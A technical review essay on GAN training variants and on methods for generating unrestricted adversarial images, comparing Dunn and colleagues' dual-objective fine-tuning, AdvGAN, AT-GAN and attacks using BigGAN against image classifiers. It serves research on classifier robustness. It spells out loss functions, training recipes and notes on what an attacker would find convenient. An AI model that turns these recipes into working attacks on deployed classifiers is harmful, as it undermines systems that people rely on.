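Under the original loss, halving α_D makes the gradient 4.6 times as large, which is how tuning counters vanishing gradients. Nearly all of this increase comes from the discriminator making less confident predictions. If α_D stays at 1 and only α_G drops to 0.5, the gradient factor rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101.

However, if the data density at an image is zero, D* and C are both 0 for every α_D, so lowering α_D cannot increase C. Most early generated images are in this position because photographs fill so little of pixel space. Lowering α_D may still help in practice, since a real discriminator is smooth and has not reached its optimum, but the formula does not guarantee it.

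The alternative loss has the opposite problem, since poor images already get large gradients. Welfert and colleagues describe a generator that places nine tenths of its output near the real data and one tenth far away. The distant images dominate the next update, which moves them closer to the real data but pushes the good images away from it. The discriminator can then confidently reject every generated image, so they all get large gradients and the generator may start to oscillate around the real data. A lower α_D helps by shrinking the factor for the worst images, from 0.99 to 0.45 in the table. An α_G above 1 shrinks it further, but may leave those images far from the real data.

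A lower learning rate would also shrink those gradients, but as Otstot points out, it would shrink all the others too. Under the alternative loss, the poor image has a factor of 0.99, and a good image that a standard discriminator scores at 0.9 has a factor of 0.10. Cutting the learning rate to 60 percent reduces these to 0.59 and 0.06. Setting α_D to 0.6 instead gives 0.56 and 0.13, so the poor image's influence falls from about ten times the good one's to about four and a half times.

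### Results on a ring, faces and classrooms

The first test uses points in a plane instead of images. The data form eight tight clusters on a circle. A run succeeds if the generator reaches all eight clusters and fails if it reaches none. Welfert and colleagues trained each setting from 200 random starting points. With the original loss, the standard GAN succeeded in 46 percent of runs and failed in 30 percent. Lowering α_D to 0.3 while keeping α_G at 1 raised successes to 87 percent and cut failures to 2 percent.

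Varying α_G made little difference here, but some evidence suggests that setting α_D and α_G separately matters. When both were lowered to 0.9, 29 percent of runs failed, about the same as with the standard GAN, while lowering only α_D to 0.9 cut failures to 16 percent.

With the alternative loss, no run failed outright, but the standard GAN found all eight clusters in only 22 percent of runs. The best of 48 settings, α_D = 0.5 and α_G = 1.2, reached 45 percent. A least squares GAN (LSGAN), an earlier design whose two networks minimise different squared errors, reached 32.5 percent. The improvement from 22 to 45 percent is too large to be luck. The lead over LSGAN is less secure, because it compares the best of 48 settings with a single LSGAN setting.

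The image tests used CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels and classroom photographs from the LSUN scene dataset at 112 × 112. All runs used the alternative loss and α_G = 1, which gave the best results. The table shows the share of runs whose final FID was below 80 for the faces and below 800 for the classrooms.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Standard GAN | α_D = 0.7 | α_D = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
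| CelebA | 0.0006 | 59.5% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| CelebA | 0.001 | 54.8% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| LSUN | 0.0001 | 92.0% | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| LSUN | 0.0002 | 36.2% | 80.4% | 90.4% |
| LSUN | 0.0005 | 12.2% | 55.1% | 66.0% |

Tuning α_D makes the GAN much less sensitive to the learning rate. It helps little if the learning rate is already good, since the standard GAN does about as well at 0.0001. An FID of 800 is so poor that the LSUN figures mostly show how many runs avoided complete failure. Each percentage is supposed to cover 50 runs, but 59.5 percent of 50 is not a whole number, so some runs must be missing. If those runs crashed, the true rates are lower.

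LSGAN was about as good as the tuned GANs on faces and clearly better on classrooms, the more varied of the two datasets. Welfert and colleagues take this as a sign that their method could be improved for larger images. They left out Wasserstein GANs because they considered the training methods too different for a fair comparison, so the experiments do not show whether tuning α works better than a gradient penalty.

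The first paper on the method also used Stacked MNIST, the dataset of three-digit combinations. With longer training or a higher learning rate, the number of combinations generated fell faster for the standard GAN and LSGAN than for GANs with a larger α. But these GANs used the same value for both networks, between 1.2 and 2, so the test provides no evidence about using separate values. The results were also better with an α above 1, whereas on the other datasets they were better with an α_D below 1. Each new dataset would apparently require a new search for good values.

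Welfert and colleagues did not test on ImageNet or use networks or batches anywhere near the size at which BigGAN collapsed, so their results are not evidence about that collapse.

### Two discriminators with opposite preferences

*Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), by Nguyen, Le and colleagues, is aimed at mode collapse. The "dual" in its name refers to a second discriminator. In their D2GAN, the discriminator D₁ gives high scores to real images and D₂ gives high scores to generated ones. Both scores can be any positive number. The three networks share one formula:

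min over G, max over D₁ and D₂, of a·E_x[ log D₁(x) ] − E_z[ D₁(G(z)) ] − E_x[ D₂(x) ] + b·E_z[ log D₂(G(z)) ]

where a and b are constants between 0 and 1. Since the generator lowers exactly what the discriminators raise, the game is still zero-sum.

For a fixed generator, the best D₁ is a·p_data(x)/p_g(x) and the best D₂ is b·p_g(x)/p_data(x). Substituting them leaves a constant plus

a·KL(p_data ‖ p_g) + b·KL(p_g ‖ p_data)

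The first divergence is large when the generator rarely makes images that are common in the data, and the second is large when it makes images that are rare in the data. Suppose the data holds equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the generator makes a dog only once in a thousand images. The first divergence is then 2.76 and the second 0.69. At one dog in a million, the first rises to 6.21, while the second stays at 0.69. Minimising only the second would therefore do little to bring the dogs back. Raising a favours variety, and raising b favours images that resemble the data.

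Nguyen and colleagues warn that the unlimited scores can grow large enough to make training unstable, and recommend small values of a and b to prevent this. The risk should be greatest for photographs, because the ratios in the best discriminators go to zero or infinity where real and generated images don't overlap.

On Stacked MNIST, D2GAN produced all 1,000 digit combinations in every run. A standard GAN produced 628 and the best competing method 955.5, but Nguyen and colleagues copied both figures from earlier papers, so differences between the networks may explain part of the gap.

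Nguyen and colleagues then trained D2GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 32 × 32 pixels. Its Inception Score was higher than that of their own version of DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, but lower than that of denoising feature matching, which adds an autoencoder to the GAN. A variant whose discriminators shared all but their last two layers scored 7.81, slightly below the full version. Scores at this level are very low for a dataset with 1,000 classes. The paper describes the ImageNet samples mainly by their varied backgrounds, such as sky, forest and water.

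D2GAN therefore shows that a GAN with two discriminators can be trained on all of ImageNet when the images are tiny, but it does not show that the method prevents mode collapse there. The count of missing modes comes from digit images, and the Inception Score cannot detect a lack of variety within a class.

Chandana and colleagues have since combined the two ideas by putting α-losses into D2GAN's formula. They prove that the generator then minimises a weighted sum of an f-divergence and its reverse, if one α is larger than the other. They tested the new version only on a ring of eight clusters, where it converged faster than D2GAN. But it also used a learning rate five times as high, and they report only one random seed, so the faster convergence may not be due to the loss.

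### Training the discriminator on attacked images

*Rob-GAN* (2019), by Liu and Hsieh, changes the discriminator's loss and applies adversarial training to the discriminator, as is done with classifiers. A PGD attack slightly alters the pixels in each batch of real images to make the discriminator err. The discriminator then trains on the altered images, with their correct labels, alongside the generator's output.

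The argument for it concerns the discriminator's slope. Suppose the discriminator now rejects all the generator's images, and the generator changes its weights from w to w_new so that it accepts them. The output must rise from about 0 to about 1, which requires roughly

1 ≤ L_D · L_G · ‖w_new − w‖

where L_D limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with the image, and L_G how fast the image changes with the weights. If L_D is large, a tiny change of weights may be enough. The generator can then fool the discriminator without drawing noticeably better images, and the contest drags on. Training on attacked images keeps L_D small near the data, so the generator has to move farther.

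The inequality gives only the minimum distance that the generator must move. Liu and Hsieh treat this minimum as an estimate of the actual distance, and the inequality does not ensure that a longer move improves the images. The idea is still plausible because, to a first approximation, training on slightly attacked images adds a penalty on the slope of the loss at real images. This is close to the R₁ penalty, which has a convergence proof.

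Liu and Hsieh built Rob-GAN on the AC-GAN and corrected its loss. The original AC-GAN trains the discriminator to classify generated images as well as real ones, so it has to learn from poor images with unreliable labels. Rob-GAN's discriminator learns classes only from real images, as in the GAN that Song and colleagues searched for adversarial examples.

They report that training converged three to seven times as fast with the attack as without it. But each PGD attack needs several extra passes through the discriminator, so the saving in computation is probably smaller. On both datasets they used, the generator also had better Inception Scores than SN-GAN, which combines spectral normalisation with a projection discriminator. The result on one of these datasets, ImageNet-143, is better evidence about varied photographs than Welfert and colleagues offer, though the dataset has only 143 of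 ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Rob-GAN's experiments give reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over to the full dataset. When an ordinary classifier was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, its slope stayed small at the training images but kept growing at test images. BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training photographs, so adversarial training might flatten the discriminator only at those photographs. At that scale, Rob-GAN might also have the same trade-off between stability and image quality as R₁.

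### Use in an attack

None of these three designs is a method for producing unrestricted adversarial examples. The (α_D, α_G)-GAN and D2GAN have no target classifier to fool, and in these experiments their generators did not take a class as input, so their images have no intended label. Rob-GAN does create adversarial examples, but they are small perturbations of real photographs, made to strengthen its discriminator. Rob-GAN can also help defend a classifier, since adding generated images to adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under a strong attack from 29.6 to 36.4 percent.

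An attacker could still use any of these methods to train a generator for a search like Song et al.'s. Rob-GAN would be the most convenient, because its generator takes a class as input and its discriminator already includes an auxiliary classifier. That classifier was trained to resist small perturbations, so images that fool the target may be less likely to fool it too.

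## Training a generator to fool the classifier and the discriminator at once

Song and colleagues introduced a method that leaves the generator unchanged and searches for latent vectors whose images fool the classifier. An attacker can instead retrain the generator so that most latent vectors produce such images. The generator's images then have to fool both the discriminator and the target classifier.

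Dunn, Melham and Kroening proposed this method in May 2019 as dual-objective GAN training. They intended it for software testing, where programs that generate test inputs tend to produce ones no user would supply. A GAN might produce realistic inputs that still expose a fault. That autumn, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) dropped the name and added two experiments, one on adversarial training and one that used a published BigGAN to attack an ImageNet classifier.

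In the May paper, Dunn and colleagues also explain why realism matters when any recognisable image can count as an attack. If a small picture of a bicycle is placed in one corner of a 240 × 240 greyscale image, the other 56,000 pixels can take any values, which gives about 10^135,000 images that a classifier should label "bicycle". They thought robustness to all of these was many years away. Robustness to realistic images alone seemed more attainable, and it would be useful wherever a person can check that each input looks natural.

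### The attack loss

Write x̂ for the generated image G(z, y), where y is the intended label, and f(x̂)_c for the target classifier's score for class c. If the attacker will accept any mistake, the attack loss is

l_att = f(x̂)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x̂)_c

When the classifier gives the intended class a score of 5 and the runner-up 3, the loss is +2. It turns negative as soon as another class takes the lead. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class t uses

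l_att = max over c ≠ t of f(x̂)_c − f(x̂)_t

which is negative when t has the highest score.

The realism loss, l_real, is the generator's usual loss in ordinary GAN training. For MNIST, Dunn and colleagues used a WGAN-GP with a conditional critic and an auxiliary classifier. The target classifier stays fixed throughout. The attacker needs the target classifier's gradients to train the generator but can generate images afterwards without access to that classifier.

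Both attack losses treat the intended label as the true one, so a label flip lowers them as much as a real attack does. Only the realism loss discourages flips, because the critic and the auxiliary classifier both learn what each digit looks like.

### Conflicting gradients

The obvious way to train on both losses is to add them up, and Dunn and colleagues report that this cripples training. They suspected that the two losses were pulling the generator's weights in opposite directions. To check, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at each training step:

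cos = (∇l_real · ∇l_att) / (‖∇l_real‖ ‖∇l_att‖)

When the cosine between the gradients of the realism and attack losses is +1, the change of weights that best improves realism also best improves the attack, and when it is −1, that change is the worst possible one for the attack. Two random directions in a space of N weights have a cosine of roughly 1/√N in size, which is almost zero for a large network. Dunn and colleagues say this is rarely more than 0.001 for their network. When they trained a generator on both losses from random initial weights, the cosine between the gradients moved towards −1.

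Other GANs with a second objective may not have this problem. MolGAN, for example, rewards its generator for molecules with drug-like properties, and Dunn and colleagues argue that a small step towards a better drug is unlikely to make the molecule less plausible. A small step towards fooling a classifier, however, probably makes an image less realistic.

A cosine near −1 between the two losses' gradients is weaker evidence of trouble than it looks. When training on a sum of two losses converges, their gradients cancel, so the cosine is exactly −1 even at the best available compromise. It therefore doesn't show whether the compromise is good. Image quality is better evidence, and Dunn and colleagues found the images subjectively better when the generator began with ordinary GAN training.

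Fooling the classifier and fooling the discriminator would conflict somewhat even if every generated image were flawless. The ordinary GAN loss rewards a generator for matching the distribution of the data, which includes how often each kind of image appears. Suppose the classifier gets 1 percent of real digits wrong and 80 percent of generated ones, and the digits it gets wrong look the same in both sets. By the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, the best discriminator would give those images a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.80), or about 0.012, of being real. It would reject them, despite their quality, because the generator produces them too often. In practice, a discriminator doesn't receive the classifier's outputs and may not detect the excess, so the attack depends partly on the discriminator being suboptimal.

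### Three changes to the training

Dunn and colleagues start with a generator that already makes realistic images, then add the attack loss in a second stage called adversarial fine-tuning. Realistic images fill a thin region of pixel space, while adversarial examples seem to lie close to almost any point in that space, so a generator that begins among realistic images should have some realistic adversarial ones nearby. With a pretrained generator, the gradients from the classifier and the discriminator conflicted much less. The attacker can also use a GAN of any architecture that someone else has trained, which avoids most of the instability and expense of training one.

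They also replaced the sum of the losses with a product. A sum keeps rewarding the generator for making a misclassified image even more misclassified, when the effort would be better spent on realism. The loss for each image during fine-tuning is

l = s(l_real) · s(l_att − κ)

where

s(u) = 1 + e^u if u ≤ 0, and 2 + u if u > 0.

The two pieces of s meet at u = 0, where both have the value 2 and a slope of 1. Above zero, s rises in a straight line, and below zero it flattens out towards 1. The constant κ is meant to set how confidently wrong the classifier must be before the reward tails off. Dunn and colleagues set it to 0. (For other values, the minus sign in the formula contradicts their description, which requires a plus.)

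Take a realism loss of −1, for which s is 1 + e^(−1), or 1.37. If the attack is failing, with a loss of +2, its factor is 4 and the product is 5.47. If it is succeeding, with a loss of −2, its factor is 1.14 and the product is 1.55. By the product rule, the gradient is

∇l = s′(l_real) s(l_att) ∇l_real + s(l_real) s′(l_att) ∇l_att

so each loss has a weight that depends on the value of the other. The table keeps the realism loss at −1.

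| Attack loss | Product | Weight on realism gradient | Weight on attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5.47 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 2.74 | 0.74 | 1.37 |
| −2 | 1.55 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| −5 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Once the classifier errs, the attack's weight drops quickly. It is less than half the weight on realism at −2 and about a fortieth at −5. Less intuitively, the product doesn't prioritize the attack while the attack is failing. The attack's weight is the same at +2 as at 0, and the weight on realism is higher.

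The product also gives zero a special meaning that it doesn't have for a Wasserstein critic. Adding a constant to all of the critic's scores leaves the critic's own loss unchanged but shifts the generator's realism loss. If the scores drifted so that the realism loss went from −1 to −5 while the images stayed the same, then at an attack loss of −2, the attack's weight would go from less than half of realism's weight to about eighteen times realism's weight.

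Even with pretraining and the product, the attack gradient dominated. The share of misclassified images soon rose to almost 100 percent, but the images became noticeably unrealistic, which puts their labels in doubt. Dunn and colleagues therefore added an attack rate, μ, which is the probability that a training step uses the product instead of the ordinary realism loss. They set μ to 0.1 on MNIST, so about 4,500 of the 45,000 fine-tuning steps in their illustrated run included the attack. Raising μ produces more misclassified images and less realistic ones. They also used a very low learning rate, 0.000005, which helps keep the generator close to where it started.

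### Results on MNIST

Dunn and colleagues attacked five MNIST classifiers with certified defences against small perturbations. One was Kolter and Wong's network, which Song and colleagues had also attacked, and the other four came from another team. To save money, Dunn and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge only the images made against Kolter and Wong's network and one undefended network.

They fine-tuned eleven copies of the generator for each target, ten to each cause a particular wrong answer and one to cause any wrong answer. From each copy they collected up to 200 images per intended digit that the classifier labelled as the attacker wanted, stopping after 100 seconds if they had fewer. In that time, they found no image intended as a 0 that the classifier labelled as a 1.

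Mechanical Turk workers then named the digit in each image. In a separate test, they saw nine MNIST images and one generated image, and picked the one they thought was generated. Random guessing would miss it 90 percent of the time. The table gives the results for the generators trained to cause any misclassification.

| Generator and target | Kept the intended label | Missed among ten |
|---|---|---|
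| Fine-tuned, Kolter and Wong's network | 80% | 50% |
| Pretrained only, Kolter and Wong's network | 66% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary network | 90% | 60% |

Dunn and colleagues call the 80 percent their attack's success rate, but it is a share of misclassified images, not of all attempts. The same is true of the 88.8 percent that Song and colleagues reported for the same defence. Song's team used the majority vote of five workers on each image, which removes some careless answers, while Dunn's team appears to have counted individual judgements. Song's search may therefore not have been better at preserving labels, despite the higher figure.

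Fine-tuning raised the share from 66 to 80 percent, and from 58 to 80 percent when the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance. The share could have risen even if the generator got no better at drawing digits. A pretrained generator rarely fools the classifier, so badly drawn digits make up a large part of the few images counted as classifier errors. Fine-tuning adds many well-drawn digits that the classifier mislabels, so the badly drawn ones would be a smaller share of the total even if the generator produced them as often as before.

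The workers found the generated image half the time, as they would if they recognised 44 percent of the generated images for certain and guessed among all ten images in the remaining cases. Fine-tuning was not the main reason, since they also found the pretrained generator's image 47 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. For the pretrained generator, the comparison covers only misclassified images, which may be worse than its usual output. The May paper's text describes the pretrained generator's images as less realistic than the fine-tuned generator's, but its figures show the reverse.

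Dunn and colleagues also repeated the test used by Song's team, which shows workers a real digit beside a generated one. Workers failed to spot 24 percent of the fine-tuned generator's images and 21.8 percent of Song's, a difference that Dunn and colleagues say is probably not statistically significant. So neither method produced digits that people would reliably accept as real.

To improve the quality of these answers, the team admitted only workers with good records, enforced a minimum time per question and nearly doubled the pay for each generated image that a worker identified. They also rejected about a tenth of the work for failing a check that the worker had read the instructions.

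To check that the generator wasn't just making slightly altered copies of its training data, Dunn and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked like MNIST ones and measured how far each was from every training image. The smallest ℓ2 distance was 3.28 and the smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.838, while typical perturbation attacks stay at about 1.5 and 0.1. A newly handwritten digit would probably be just as far from the nearest training image, so these distances show only that the generated images are not small perturbations of the training set.

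### Evidence about label flips

About 20,000 images made against each network were also tested on the other networks to see whether the attack transferred. One of the five certified networks did badly on every set, mislabelling 48 to 68 percent of the images made against the others. The remaining networks mislabelled between 1.3 and 47.6 percent. Four of the five certified networks mislabelled at most 2.7 percent of the images made against the ordinary network. An attacker without access to the target network therefore could not rely on this method.

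The same figures also give some evidence about label flips, provided that Dunn and colleagues counted a mistake whenever the answer differed from the intended label. A good classifier would give a flipped digit its new label, which would count as a mistake. Yet one certified network gave the intended label to 91 percent of the images made against Kolter and Wong's network, while the workers did so for only 80 percent. For the images made against the ordinary network, the rates were 98.7 percent for the same certified network and 90 percent for the workers.

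Clean flips from one digit to another must therefore have been fairly rare. The workers' other disagreements probably came from malformed or ambiguous digits and from careless answers. Classifiers may also detect traces of the intended digit that people can't see, which would make flips look rarer than they were.

### The claimed speedup

Dunn and colleagues say that their method is 400 to 2,000 times as fast as Song's search, based on the number of network passes needed to produce an image. Their fine-tuned generator needs one pass, whereas Song's search takes 100 to 500 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier.

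Wang and colleagues got a result in the same range with a similar method, AT-GAN. Their retrained generator made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, at least 750 times as fast as the search.

The claim leaves out the computation needed for fine-tuning. On MNIST, 45,000 steps with 100 images each use 4.5 million images. Each image needs at least a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the discriminator, which makes 18 million passes, not counting the discriminator's own updates. That many passes would be enough for 9,000 to 45,000 searches. Search therefore takes much less computation for a few hundred adversarial images, and fine-tuning is worthwhile only for someone who wants tens of thousands.

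The attacker also has to repeat the fine-tuning for each new classifier and, in these experiments, for each wrong class they want it to predict. The search can switch to another classifier or wrong class without retraining the generator.

### Thirty rounds of adversarial training

Tens of thousands of adversarial images can be used for adversarial training. Dunn and colleagues tested whether this could teach a classifier to resist their attack. They began with a pretrained generator and a trained MNIST classifier. In each round, they fine-tuned the generator against the current classifier for a fixed period, starting each time from the original pretrained weights. They then added 80,000 of the generator's adversarial images to the classifier's training set and trained the classifier further until it was almost 100 percent accurate.

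In each of the first few rounds, fine-tuning raised the share of generated images that fooled the classifier to over 80 percent. The result was much the same after 30 rounds and hundreds of thousands of updates to the classifier. When Dunn and colleagues used Song's search instead, adversarial training stopped the attack.

Dunn and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack can change. The search chooses among the images of one fixed generator, so the classifier can eventually learn to label nearly all of them. A generator that can change its weights in every round can keep finding kinds of image that the classifier hasn't seen, and they think it unlikely to run out. A related argument in the May paper is that the search looks for plausible edge cases within the distribution the GAN has learned, while the attack loss pulls a fine-tuned generator partly out of that distribution.

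The experiment depends heavily on the intended labels. People checked labels only for the attacks on Kolter and Wong's network and on the ordinary network, not for the later rounds of adversarial training. The "over 80 percent" figure was therefore counted automatically and includes any label flips.

Flips may become more common in later rounds, because as a classifier gets better at recognising odd-looking 1s, drawing something that isn't a 1 becomes a relatively easier way to lower the attack loss. Mislabelled images could also weaken the classifier. After 30 rounds, its training set held 2.4 million generated images, 40 for every real one. If Dunn and colleagues used the intended digits as training labels, and a fifth of the generated images no longer showed those digits, nearly half a million images would have doubtful labels. To learn that some 7s are labelled 7 and others 1, the classifier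 would have to rely on incidental details of the generated images, which a newly fine-tuned generator can change.

On the other hand, every round started from the same pretrained generator, and the attack rate is meant to keep the images realistic. If the later rounds used the MNIST setting of 0.1, nine in ten training steps rewarded only realistic images of the intended class. The transfer evidence also suggests that clean flips were uncommon in the attack on Kolter and Wong's network. Most of the later successes may well have been real, and human labels for a few hundred images from round 30 would have shown whether they were.

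The defence also updated its attacks less often than adversarial training against PGD normally does. PGD training makes new attacks on the current classifier for every batch, so the attacks stay current as the classifier changes. Here the classifier trained on examples from 30 snapshots of the generator, and each time the attacker then fine-tuned the generator against the updated classifier. Fine-tuning a generator for every batch would take far too much compute, so the result shows that a practical version of adversarial training failed, but not that a classifier can't learn to resist this kind of attack.

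### AdvGAN

An earlier method also trains a generator against a discriminator and a classifier, but its output is a perturbation instead of an image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, called it AdvGAN. Its generator takes a real image x and returns a pattern G(x) to add to it, so the adversarial image is x + G(x). Training minimises

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

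where L_adv falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer and L_GAN falls as the discriminator takes x + G(x) for a real image. The last term,

L_hinge = E_x[ max( 0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c ) ]

charges the generator for any perturbation larger than c.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), a comparison of tools for testing image classifiers, makes the same distinction. It describes AdvGAN as a network that creates perturbations for legitimate inputs, and notes that generative methods working in a compressed space can produce realistic inputs far from the dataset. The quality of those inputs depends on the generative model and its training data.

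Starting from a real photograph greatly reduces both of Dunn and colleagues' difficulties, because the photograph already has a true label and most of the realism. Xiao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with 100 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01, and every attack succeeded. They then showed 50 workers pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one in 49.4 percent of 500 answers, about the rate expected from guessing.

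In the May paper, Dunn and colleagues pointed out that AdvGAN's altered MNIST digits have visible flaws, which people would probably have noticed in a similar test. From this they conjectured that their own method's flaws would be easier to disguise in photographs than in digits, because a cluttered image hides small faults. This assumes that the generator's faults are small, which is a much bigger assumption for a GAN that generates the whole photograph than for one that adds faint noise to a real one.

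On MNIST, the discriminator made AdvGAN's attack more successful. The attack succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with the full loss and 91.1 percent without L_GAN, under the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. A realism loss and an attack loss therefore don't always conflict. AdvGAN's discriminator has fewer flaws to detect because most of the picture is already real.

The limit on the perturbation makes AdvGAN much less effective against a classifier trained to resist perturbations. In a public contest to attack Aleksander Madry's adversarially trained MNIST network, AdvGAN came first among the reported attacks that had no access to the network. The network's accuracy under this attack was 92.76 percent, so AdvGAN fooled it on about 7 percent of the images. When Xiao and colleagues used the network's gradients during training, AdvGAN fooled it on about 11 percent.

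AdvGAN has an advantage when the attacker has no access to the classifier's internals. Xiao and colleagues train a local copy to match the target classifier's outputs, and keep updating it with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images. The resulting attacks fooled three undefended MNIST classifiers between 90.1 and 94.0 percent of the time, compared with between 30.7 and 87.3 percent when the copy was trained only on ordinary images. The procedure doesn't depend on perturbing real images, so an attacker could presumably combine it with Dunn and colleagues' method.

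Like a fine-tuned generator, AdvGAN is fast once trained. It made 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, though Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes training time.

### AT-GAN

AT-GAN, short for Adversarial Transfer on GAN, makes images from scratch as Dunn and colleagues' method does, but keeps them realistic in a different way. Wang and colleagues first train a WGAN-GP with an auxiliary classifier. They then make a copy of the generator, G_attack, freeze the original, G_orig, and train the copy to minimise

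L = α L_a + β L_d

where L_a is lower when the target classifier is surer of the wrong class, and

L_d = E_z[ ‖G_orig(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖₂ ]

measures how far the copy's image is from the one that the original generator makes from the same latent vector. The term ρ is random noise. In at least one set of MNIST experiments, it changed 200 of the 784 pixels by up to 0.5 each.

This second stage has no discriminator. It uses ordinary training on a fixed loss instead of two networks learning against each other, so the cycling that Mescheder and colleagues found in GAN training can't arise. The drawback is that L_d uses pixel distance as a proxy for realism. A discriminator can penalize a stray stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 and ignore a slightly thicker line, but L_d penalizes both according to how much the pixels change.

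Wang and colleagues call AT-GAN's results "non-constrained" adversarial examples to distinguish them from Song's unrestricted ones, which, by Wang and colleagues' definition, lie close to a starting latent vector. Song's own definition has no such limit, so AT-GAN's successful images are unrestricted adversarial examples in the original sense. They are arguably more constrained than Dunn and colleagues' examples, since each must resemble a particular image. Wang and colleagues observe that with a very large β their loss resembles that of a perturbation attack.

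The May paper's objection to Song's search applies here too. If a classifier does very well on everything that the original generator can draw, a method that stays close to those drawings has less to find than one that may leave them. AT-GAN nevertheless had high success rates, even against four MNIST classifiers that had gone through adversarial training with iterative attacks such as PGD:

| Classifier | PGD success | PGD distortion | AT-GAN success | AT-GAN distortion |
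|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9% | 6.08 | 93.3% | 4.99 |
| B | 36.2% | 5.52 | 96.0% | 4.81 |
| C | 9.6% | 4.25 | 91.2% | 4.64 |
| D | 81.1% | 6.06 | 98.7% | 5.82 |

PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The distortions are averages and, judging by their size, ℓ2 distances. If so, AT-GAN altered its digits about as much overall as PGD did. The workers in Song's study had easily picked out PGD digits made with a similar limit, but AT-GAN's changes may be less noticeable because a generator can reshape strokes instead of scattering grey specks as PGD does.

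But a distance of about 5 is also greater than the 3.28 between one of Dunn and colleagues' generated digits and its nearest neighbour in the training set. L_d therefore allows changes large enough to produce a different digit. The success rates are automatic counts, so they would include such cases.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that AT-GAN's digits kept their identity. In a plot that groups similar images, these digits fell into separate classes much as the test images did, while those from the other attacks were mixed up. Wang and colleagues criticise Song's search because it needs people to check its images, but their own loss doesn't remove that need.

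The AT-GAN paper also gives a proof that AT-GAN's images follow nearly the same distribution as the original generator's. It assumes that no image moves by more than ε, and concludes that the KL divergence between the two distributions goes to zero along with ε. This doesn't follow, because a small distance between paired images doesn't imply a small difference between the two probability densities. In the example of two parallel line segments from the Wasserstein GAN paper, each point is only |θ| away from its partner, yet the KL divergence is infinite until the segments coincide. The limit wouldn't help an attacker anyway, because as ε goes to zero, G_attack turns back into the original generator and fools the classifier no more often than before.

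AT-GAN's images transferred about as unreliably as Dunn and colleagues' did. Wang and colleagues made images to fool classifier A and tested them on classifier C. With ordinary training, C mislabelled 71.5 percent of AT-GAN's images and 97.5 percent of PGD's. With each of three kinds of adversarial training, it mislabelled between 13.5 and 17.3 percent of AT-GAN's images and at most 6.5 percent of PGD's.

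## Attacking ImageNet classifiers with pretrained GANs

Training a GAN on ImageNet takes thousands of core-hours and may end in collapse, so attackers start from a published, pretrained generator. Some retrain it, while others keep its weights fixed and change its activations as it generates a particular image.

### Fine-tuning BigGAN

In the autumn 2019 version of their paper, Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned a published BigGAN to fool ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier. The generator covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and they used the same method as on MNIST.

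When any wrong label counted as a success, more than 99 percent of the generated images fooled the classifier within 40 gradient steps. Training from scratch takes about 100,000 steps, 2,500 times as many. Each BigGAN step took about a hundred times as long as an MNIST step, so the 40 steps took about as long as 4,000 MNIST steps, less than a tenth of the 45,000 in the illustrated MNIST run. Getting the classifier to assign a particular wrong label was harder, taking about 100 steps to succeed with more than 10 percent of the images.

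Image quality suffered badly, with the Inception Score typically falling from 70 to 12, below the 21.1 that Shirvani lists for an early conditional GAN on ImageNet. The attack's success may account for some of this fall, because images that fool ResNet-152 may also confuse Inception, which lowers the score even if people see nothing wrong. But Dunn and colleagues' MNIST attacks transferred unreliably between networks, so this probably doesn't explain a fall of more than four fifths.

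The 99 percent was counted automatically, since people judged only the MNIST images. It would be high even if fine-tuning had ruined the generator. A classifier must assign every image to one of its 1,000 classes, and random choices for meaningless images would miss the intended class 99.9 percent of the time. The 10 percent for a chosen wrong class is harder to reach by accident, because random choices would match that class only 0.1 percent of the time. But BigGAN can generate the chosen class as well as the intended one, so some of those images may be label flips. Without human labels, neither figure shows how many unrestricted adversarial examples the method found.

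In May, Dunn and colleagues had predicted that photographs would be easier to attack than digits because clutter hides small faults. They also cited other researchers' proof that classes with more varied images are more susceptible to adversarial perturbations. The attack did fool the classifier quickly, but the images' Inception Score of 12 suggests that their faults were too large for clutter to hide.

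### What a published checkpoint leaves unsolved

An attacker who starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained network, avoids nearly all the computation of training. The instability remains, because fine-tuning still trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN's generator collapses immediately if the discriminator stops training while the generator continues, so an attacker needs a matching discriminator as well as the generator, and has to keep training both.

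BigGAN's best checkpoints also tend to come from shortly before a collapse, so some of the drop in quality that Dunn and colleagues saw might have happened without the attack loss. Continuing ordinary training from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps would show how much of the drop the attack loss caused.

The attacker is also limited by the checkpoint's classes, image size and faults. BigGAN is no use for attacking a classifier of X-ray images, for example, so the attacker would have to find or train an X-ray generator.

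### Changing BigGAN's inner features

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, avoided GAN training altogether. They froze a published BigGAN-deep that makes 512 × 512 ImageNet images, and changed its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If layer i normally turns the activations a_(i−1) into g_i(a_(i−1)), the altered network computes

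a_i = g_i(a_(i−1)) + σ_i ⊙ p_i

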